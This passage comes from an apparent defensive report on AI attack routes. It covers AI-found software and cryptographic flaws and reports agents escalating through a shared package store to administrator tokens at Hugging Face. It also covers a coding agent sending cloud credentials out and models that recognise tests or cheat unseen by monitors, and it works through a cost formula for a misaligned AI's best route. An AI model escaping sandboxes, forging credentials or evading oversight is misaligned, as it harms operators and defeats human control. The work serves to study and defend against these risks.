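These examples may make AI look more conventional than it is. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them reliably. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser were real. Nobody can build such a detector for a kind of weakness that nobody has thought of, so a person would have to assess any report of a new class. The search therefore favored known classes. In April, Carlini and colleagues also couldn't discuss over 99% of the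 flaws they had found, because the software's makers hadn't fixed them yet.

The largest improvement was in turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit for known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. One of its browser attacks joined four flaws and escaped two sandboxes, which is some evidence that it can combine flaws in novel ways.

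But the same skill makes old flaws more useful. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw on any machine without the patch. In the choice rule, a better model has a lower C for both known and new flaws, so it won't necessarily choose the new ones.

### From coding errors to mathematical flaws

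Mythos Preview's early findings in cryptography were mistakes programmers had made in applying sound methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported flaws in the methods themselves.

One concerned HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they hadn't established whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one and developed the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest keys, the attack cut the expected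 work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The version with 128-bit keys scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large its safety margin is. The best attack of its kind on seven rounds had to try 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a mathematical fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. Overall, the attack became 200 to 800 times faster. It is still far from practical, because the attacker would need the defender to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

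Neither attack affected a system in use. Both fit the second grade because cryptographers already knew what kind of symmetry would weaken HAWK, and the AES attack improved on a long series of similar attacks.

The AES search also bears on whether models look for unusual ideas by default. At first Mythos Preview found nothing and attributed this to the cipher's strength. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems without trying, it rewrote its instructions to look for new ideas. Later it wanted to switch to another cipher, but the researcher refused, and the model found the fingerprint a few days later. A misaligned AI working in secret would have nobody to insist that it continue, and one with the same habits might abandon a strong target and use a leaked password instead. However, this habit may not last. Anthropic's October 2026 paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm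 for 3-SAT* credits a newer internal model with finding the central algorithm without human input.

### The December 2026 announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company to mathematical flaws in cryptography that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are in the mathematics itself, and not in anyone's code, they were there from the start. The companies had already told the US government. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

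In a December 2 warning, three US agencies said that the discoveries concern some systems currently in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

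Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave some independent confirmation the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies, not criminals. The agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. It did not change its own 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

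The main candidates are two common families of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a huge number. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of working out how many times an operation was repeated on the points of a curve. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research did not break RSA-2048, a version that online finance uses, according to bloomingbit's summary, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI say that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics.

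That leaves elliptic curves as the most likely target. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken if any attack is faster than trying every key, even if the attack would take too long to carry out. By December 7, nobody with direct knowledge had publicly confirmed that these curves were affected.

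Anthropic's separate release of four papers about lattices on November 30 has confused the discussion. One of the papers describes how a quantum computer could attack the post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this attack is purely theoretical and that the other three papers support the security of lattice methods.

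Outsiders can't grade the December discovery without the methods. People have attacked ciphers with mathematics for centuries, so it is at least a new flaw of a known class. It might deserve the third grade if it depends on a kind of mathematical connection that no cryptographer had considered relevant. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about it.

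Even at the second grade, a practical attack of this kind could do far more damage than most new flaws. An AI that could forge digital signatures wouldn't need to steal credentials that rely on them, and changing passwords or restricting permissions wouldn't fix the underlying mathematical weakness.

Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Engineers adopted it because they feared quantum computers, but it also protects that traffic from eavesdroppers who exploit an unforeseen weakness in the older methods. It doesn't necessarily stop forged signatures, because signature methods have to be replaced separately.

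### Two mathematical results

The December methods are secret, but AI has also found published results that mathematicians had missed for decades. Those results show more clearly what a wide search can do.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each condition in the problem offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2^n choices. Cleverer methods than trying them all have long existed, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least

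2^(δn)

steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed δ above zero. Doubling the number of variables would then always double the exponent.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, and Anthropic posted its own. Both showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. To illustrate, if the exponent grew like the square root of n, quadrupling the number of variables would only double it. Such a result concerns very large problems and doesn't by itself provide a fast program for ordinary ones. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments lost their support.

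Lance Fortnow's October 2026 post *The Exponential Time Refutation* notes that OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People had not thought of the solution, but they could understand it once they saw it. In Arbital's terms, this is evidence for ordinary cognitive uncontainability and against the strong form, at least in this case.

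The Jacobian conjecture concerned formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one formula turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and you can undo it by subtracting y² from the first number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another formula of this type can always undo the first.

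In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, showing that the conjecture is false for lists of three or more numbers. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs produce the same output, which makes it impossible to recover the original input from the output alone. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes it as extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. So the model needed good judgment about where to look, not just more attempts than people could make.

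### Why easy checking favors a wide search

Suppose a fraction q of ideas work, it costs g to produce an idea, and it costs v to check one. The average cost of finding an idea that works is

(g + v)/q

Each run in Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost about $20. The table uses this figure for g. The success rate of one idea in 1,000 is an assumption, and the costs of checking are invented.

| Cost of producing an idea | Automatic check at $1 | Expert check at $5,000 |
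|---|---|---|
| $20 | $21,000 | $5.02 million |
| $0.20 | $1,200 | $5.00 million |

If producing ideas takes one hundredth of the resources, an AI that can check them automatically uses about 94% fewer resources overall, but one that relies on experts to check them saves almost nothing. A wide search is therefore most useful where right answers are rare and easy to recognize.

Even in mathematics and cryptography, checking isn't always easy. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green contrasts the HAWK attack, which anyone can run to see whether it recovers keys, with the AES attack, which speeds up an attack that is still impossible to carry out. A computer-checked proof can help confirm a result like the AES attack, but experts still have to check that the proof states the right claim. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers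 then spent nearly a month confirming it.

### Attacks without a quick check

All of these searches had definite goals, fairly reliable checks and harmless failures. If a proposed counterexample is wrong, the model can discard it without harming anyone. An AI that attacks a working institution has none of these advantages.

Such an AI would have to rely on its own judgment of each plan. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would work, and the AI approves every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it would approve one good plan and about 50 bad ones, so about 2% of the approved plans would work. Considering ten times as many plans would give it ten times as many of both, so the share would stay the same. It could only learn which ones work by trying them. If each attempt carried a 2% risk of detection, the chance of making 50 attempts unnoticed would be about 36%.

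Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI would be equally good at inventing new ways to take over a company, because plans like that still need real experiments.

An AI can often develop attacks on software and cryptography offline. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview analyze closed-source programs offline, without the original code. In July, Anthropic described a practical attack on a weakened form of a cipher called LEA. It tested the attack by choosing a random key and checking that the attack recovered it. An attacker can also practice on its own keys and contact the target only when the method works. It may not have to break in, since the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

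But practice improves only the steps that an AI can practice. Suppose a path has one software exploit and two steps that depend on people or live monitoring, each with a 60% chance of success. If practice raises the exploit's chance from 20% to 99%, the whole path's chance rises from about 7% to 36%, and further practice on the exploit adds almost nothing. We should therefore expect an AI to use new flaws mostly against technical barriers, such as sandboxes, and familiar methods to get past people.

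An outsider's private copy may also differ from the real target in its version or settings, and many companies use internal tools that outsiders can't get. An AI agent that writes or maintains those tools can read their code and settings as part of its job. It may therefore be able to test much more of an attack path in advance, although it would still need somewhere to do so unnoticed.

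## Estimating the likely route and dividing defensive effort

An agent that maintains a company's software has different routes open to it than one that answers customers' emails, so the route a misaligned AI would take depends on the system. But a team that runs a particular system can make a rough estimate, which is usually enough to decide what to fix first.

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) set out the basic method. The defender starts from an attacker's goal and lists the ways of reaching it, breaking each into steps. The costs of required steps add up, but when the attacker has alternatives, only the cheapest one matters. In one example, thieves want to open a safe, and the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs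 $60,000, because the thieves switch to another method, presumably threats.

### The procedure

For an AI system, the method has six steps:

1. List the AI's permissions and dependencies: its accounts, keys and tools, the network addresses it can reach, the people who act on its output, and every service it shares with other systems.
2. For each harmful result, write down the routes that lead to it, and grade each step on the four-grade scale.
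3. Estimate each route's chance of success (p), chance of detection (d) and cost to the AI (C).
4. Use the choice rule, W = p·V − C − d·L, to find the route that is worth most to the AI.
5. Close that route, calculate again, and repeat until no route is worth trying or the next fix would cost more than the harm it prevents.
6. Start again whenever the AI, its permissions or the system changes.

Dependencies are easy to forget. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package store that did. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, points out that the entire escalation ran through this shared service, which had broader access than it needed. A list of the agents' own permissions would not have shown this route.

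Some routes will be missing from any list. Schneier admits that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary. Two teams working separately can also estimate how many routes they missed. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, a second lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The true total is probably higher, because people with similar training overlook the same things.

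Tests can provide some of the other numbers. A team can let the same model attack a copy of the system to estimate p and C, and have its own staff follow part of a route to see whether anyone notices. These estimates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that a year earlier the most capable models could spot flaws but couldn't reliably exploit them, and that now they can.

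Defenders should also estimate a fix's effect before paying for it. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, use almost the same calculation for a software company whose competitor might steal its unfinished code. The example comes from a real analysis with the figures changed. The competitor could bribe a programmer, hire a hacker or hire a robber. Robbery is by far the most profitable, and the whole scheme is worth $319,000 to the competitor. For $2 million, one security firm would halve the robber's chance of breaking in, which would reduce the scheme's value to −$896,000. For $1 million, another firm would double the thieves' chance of getting caught, but the scheme would still be worth $219,000, so the company would be wasting its money.

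Buldas and colleagues assume that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently and that every motive can be given a monetary value. They admit that terrorists fit the model badly. Some misaligned AIs might also fit it badly.

W also leaves out the harm a route could do to people, because it measures only what the route is worth to the AI. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, or "blast radius", which grows as the agent gets more access. The team should therefore record possible damage separately and, if two routes have a similar W, close the more damaging one first.

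### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The AI's goal is worth V = 100, and its loss if caught is L = 100.

| Route | p | d | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 29 |
| New flaw of a known class | 0.4 | 0.15 | 10 | 15 |
| New class | 0.1 | 0.02 | 30 | −22 |

For the leaked credential, W is 60 − 1 − 30 = 29, so the AI would use it. Suppose the operator then replaces old credentials, makes new ones expire sooner and monitors their use. The credential route's chance of success falls to 0.1 and its chance of detection rises to 0.5, so its W falls to −41. The best remaining route is a new flaw of a known class, with a W of 15, so the operator has cut the AI's expected gain by about half.

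Suppose the operator leaves the credentials unchanged, but the AI can run many independent copies that search with little effort. For a new flaw, p rises to 0.55 and C falls to 1, so W is 39. For a new class, p rises to 0.5 and C falls to 3, so W is 45. The AI would now choose the new class, although the leaked credential still works as well as before.

This result depends on the copies being independent. If they think alike, p for a new class might be only 0.3, and that route would be worth 25. The example leaves the new flaw's p unchanged, because similar copies can still divide up a program and search it for familiar mistakes.

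| Situation | Leaked credential | New flaw | New class | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 29 | 15 | −22 | Leaked credential |
| Tighter credentials | −41 | 15 | −22 | New flaw |
| Cheap search by independent copies | 29 | 39 | 45 | New class |
| Cheap search by copies that think alike | 29 | 39 | 25 | New flaw |

### Which figures decide the result

Making search take fewer resources wouldn't be enough to change the AI's choice. If searching took no resources in the starting figures, the new flaw would be worth 25 and the new class 8, both less than the credential's 29. For the AI to choose differently, the search would also have to succeed more often.

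When search takes few resources, the new class is the best route only if its p is above 0.44. This p is the hardest number in the table to estimate, because it concerns a kind of weakness nobody has thought of. A team that concludes its AI would use a new class is therefore relying mostly on a guess about p.

The AI's loss if caught, L, matters almost as much. When search takes little effort and L = 0, the leaked credential is worth 59, the new flaw 54 and the new class 47, so the AI would use the leaked credential. It would switch to the new flaw once L is above about 33, and to the new class once L is above about 54. The same AI could therefore use a leaked credential in a test where it has nothing to lose and a new class of weakness in a deployment where it has a lot to lose. In most of the 2026 transcripts, the agents had little to lose.

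How much detection hurts the AI also depends on when it happens. An AI that has already copied itself to an outside server may not care who finds out. The formula from Buldas and colleagues has separate penalties for attackers caught after a success and after a failure. If our AI's penalty after a success is zero, the cheap-search figures become about 47 for the credential, 47 for the new flaw and 46 for the new class, which is practically a tie.

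Buldas and colleagues say that estimates within an order of magnitude are often good enough. That is true when one route is far ahead, like the robbery in their example, but not when the leading routes are worth 45 and 39. In that case, it is better for the team to look for a fix that makes all of them worth less to the attacker than to spend long arguing about which one is ahead.

### Ordinary fixes against novel routes

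The example assumed that tighter credentials affect only the credential route. In practice, intruders who use a novel flaw usually need credentials later, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Suppose that both novel routes need a usable credential after the initial flaw, and that the AI finds one 80% of the time. If tighter credentials reduce that to 20%, each route succeeds only a quarter as often. With the starting figures, the value of the new flaw falls from 15 to −15, and no route is worth trying. If independent copies can search with little effort, the value of the new flaw falls from 39 to about −2 and that of the new class from 45 to 7.5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from tightening credentials, which doesn't address the novel flaw itself. If the operator also raises the chance of detecting the new-class route from 2% to 10%, the value of that route drops just below zero.

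In the June attack on the package store, the agents could not exploit the novel flaw without a credential. OpenAI explains that an agent used the credential that all the agents shared to get a genuine renewal token. It submitted this token with a forged administrator's token, and the store wrongly returned a valid administrator's token. After OpenAI removed that credential and blocked the flawed function, agents still got ordinary access tokens without logging in, but they failed to turn these into administrator access. They needed another new flaw, on July 13, to get the key that signs administrators' tokens.

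A few novel flaws, such as a way to forge digital signatures, let an intruder in without stolen credentials. The operator needs defenses against these flaws that work however the intruder gets in.

### Defenses that don't need a list of attacks

A limit on what an AI is permitted to do, like the one Arbital recommends, applies to every method that needs the withheld permission, including methods that a defense based on a list of known attacks would miss.

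InfoQ (2026) describes a test in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a plausible instruction to fetch credentials for the company's Amazon cloud account and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request appeared to come from someone with the right to make it, so approvals and software that tries to infer intent were of little help. Blocking the agent from reading the credentials or contacting the address would have worked, and it would also work if the agent had the idea itself. Asking people to approve each action is a much weaker barrier. Forkast reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, although many of those requests were presumably harmless.

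But one restriction is rarely enough. According to Elastic, which sells security software, a list of permitted web addresses stopped OpenAI's agents from making Hugging Face's servers fetch cloud credentials over the network, but the agents then made the servers read local files. Elastic recommends watching for outcomes that many attack routes share, such as a data-processing program that suddenly opens a command line, or a stolen credential in use from an unusual place. Elastic has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound because such a monitor doesn't need to detect the flaw that let the intruder in.

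Decoys follow the same principle. A honey token is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use sets off an alarm. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarizes a panel of security specialists held after the Hugging Face incident. One panelist, Joshua Wright, expects decoys and isolation to stay useful much longer than software that looks for known attack patterns, because future models will learn from published accounts of attacks and change their methods.

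OpenAI reached similar conclusions. It now advises organizations to use several independent controls each for preventing an attack, detecting it and limiting the damage, and never to assume that any one control is fully reliable. Independence matters because a shared weakness can defeat every control at once. If an attack has to get past three layers that each stop 90% of attempts, and the layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If there is also a 5% chance that the intruder gets a single key that switches off all three, about 51 in 1,000 get through.

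OpenAI is therefore putting one layer of network restrictions around each sandbox and a separate one around the whole cluster, and is preventing the programs inside from changing either. High-risk agents are no longer allowed to reach the internet even indirectly, through a service that has access. OpenAI also wants its own AI agents to keep attacking these defenses, because staff open new gaps by accident, for example when several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks add up to one.

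OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and AISI found that some models cheat without writing down any reasoning. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on this monitoring alone.

The AI's patience weakens some familiar defenses. Miggo, a security company, quotes a warning from Anthropic that measures based on friction are "much less effective against an adversary with unlimited patience." Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* advises companies to assume an intruder is already inside and to give agents only the permissions each task requires. According to a summary of that guide on jc-aiwiki, defenses should be judged by whether they make an attack impossible or only tedious. Rate limits and text-message login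 codes only make it tedious.

Defenses that make an attack tedious can still help if somebody is watching, because each extra attempt the AI has to make could set off an alarm.

### Dividing the effort

| Work | Known flaws | New flaws of known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and replacing credentials | Closes them | Breaks later steps | Breaks later steps |
| Removing permissions | Limits what they expose | Limits what they expose | Limits what they expose |
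| Searching for flaws with AI | Finds leftovers | Closes some before an attack | Helps little |
| Recognizing known attack patterns | Detects many | Detects some | Detects almost none |
| Independent isolation layers | Contain the damage | Contain the damage | Often contain the damage |
| Decoys and alarms on outcomes | Detect later steps | Detect later steps | Detect later steps |

None of this necessarily helps in an unmodeled domain. Alarms inside the Bell cipher machine wouldn't have noticed an antenna across the street.

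Defenders should spend each extra hour on whatever most reduces the value of the AI's best route. Work on another route gains little until that route becomes the best one, unless the fix affects several routes together. This favors work on permissions, credentials and isolation over narrower fixes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide hosted by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, puts privilege first among its five groups of risks. In July, the Directorate (2026) added that AI-specific security measures should complement established practice, not replace it.

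Verizon's figures suggest that most operators haven't finished the basics. Such an operator might reasonably start by putting half its effort into credentials, permissions and patches, a third into isolation, monitoring and response, and a sixth into searching for new flaws and unlisted routes, though no study supports these exact shares. Once the basics are done, an AI developer whose agents run in thousands of copies, with plenty of computing power and access to the developer's research systems, should move effort from the first group to the other two.

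Starting with a small part of the system also helps. Rich Mogull, another member of the SANS panel, suggests choosing the one to three most valuable groups of applications, strengthening the boundaries around them, and then adding decoys.

How the operator should deal with new flaws depends on how quickly it can repair them. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI won't give attackers a permanent advantage, partly because defenders can find, verify and patch some flaws automatically. Others, such as those in standard web applications in the cloud, are hard to find but easy to patch, so searching for them with AI is worthwhile. If nobody can update a machine for months, putting a barrier around it is more useful than listing its new flaws.

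Some of the incident-response budget should go to tools that will work in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It instead used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

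Actions that can't be undone justify some loss of convenience. Cybersecurity Dive quotes government guidance that calls for a person to approve any action "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records, and that prioritizes reversibility and containment over efficiency. People approve requests readily, so a backup that the agent can't reach probably adds more protection than another approval prompt.

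### How the judgment goes wrong

A team that has just had an incident tends to prepare for the same one again. Learning from past attacks can still be a sound strategy. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who starts with no knowledge of a system's weaknesses, and only reacts to attacks, can eventually do almost as well as the best fixed defense chosen with complete knowledge. But this defender has to move resources gradually toward the parts that attackers have used, rather than move everything to the site of the latest attack and leave the rest open.

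The proof also depends on conditions that a misaligned AI could break. The defender has to notice the attacks, move resources freely, and survive each attack. It may have to survive about ten times as many attacks to come within 1% of the best defense as to come within 10%. An operator can learn this way from agents that cheat on tests or read files they shouldn't, but not from an AI that copies itself out of the company's control, because the operator might not get another chance to adjust its defenses.

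A plan in which every item refers to a past incident is a sign of this mistake. In early July, OpenAI made repairs that targeted the flaw its agents had just used, and those repairs lasted about two days. The July attack was also loud and repetitive, so defenses that worked against it might miss a careful AI. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute recommends rehearsing for a quiet version of the attack.

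Other teams neglect the basics because exotic threats are more interesting. Schneier observed in 1999 that people worried about key length in PGP, a program for encrypting email, although an attacker could much more easily record what the user typed. He compared longer keys to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. A company today may be making the same mistake if it has a detailed plan for new classes of attack but can't say which of its agents hold administrator credentials. Some exotic threats do deserve work, as the December discoveries in cryptography show, but it is a mistake to leave known weaknesses unfixed in order to do that work.

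A clean test result is easy to overrate. If an agent misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 times a month would misbehave about 100 times.

The AI may also behave differently when it suspects a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests. The share was higher in some of the most relevant situations, such as shutdown. Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model would misbehave in 90% of tests, passing one test lowers our estimate to about 1%. If it usually recognizes tests and misbehaves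 in only 20% of them, passing lowers our estimate only to about 8%.

This error shows in a report that gives the result but omits the number of trials, which routes were open and whether the model seemed to suspect a test. A test with an easy-to-find password also can't show what the AI would do without one, so the team should repeat it with the ordinary routes closed.

Finally, a belief in novel routes can become impossible to disprove. If agents use leaked passwords, a believer can say the agents didn't need anything better. If the agents find nothing once the passwords are gone, the believer can say they are hiding their abilities. Either explanation may be right in a particular case, but someone who always has such an explanation will never change the budget in response to evidence.

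The remedy is to write down beforehand which results would lower the estimate. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its AI can find a new class of weakness in a copy of the system, and that an AI with this ability would succeed in 40% of serious attempts. After five failures, the team should lower its estimate to about 3%, provided that the attempts were different enough to count as independent and the AI was really trying. If those conditions hold and the team still estimates 30%, it is not taking the test results into account.

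People who expect only ordinary routes can make the opposite mistake of calling every new attack familiar after the fact, since almost any attack resembles an older one in some way. They could have done this with Spectre. A team can guard against this by writing down, before testing, what kind of finding it would count as a new class.
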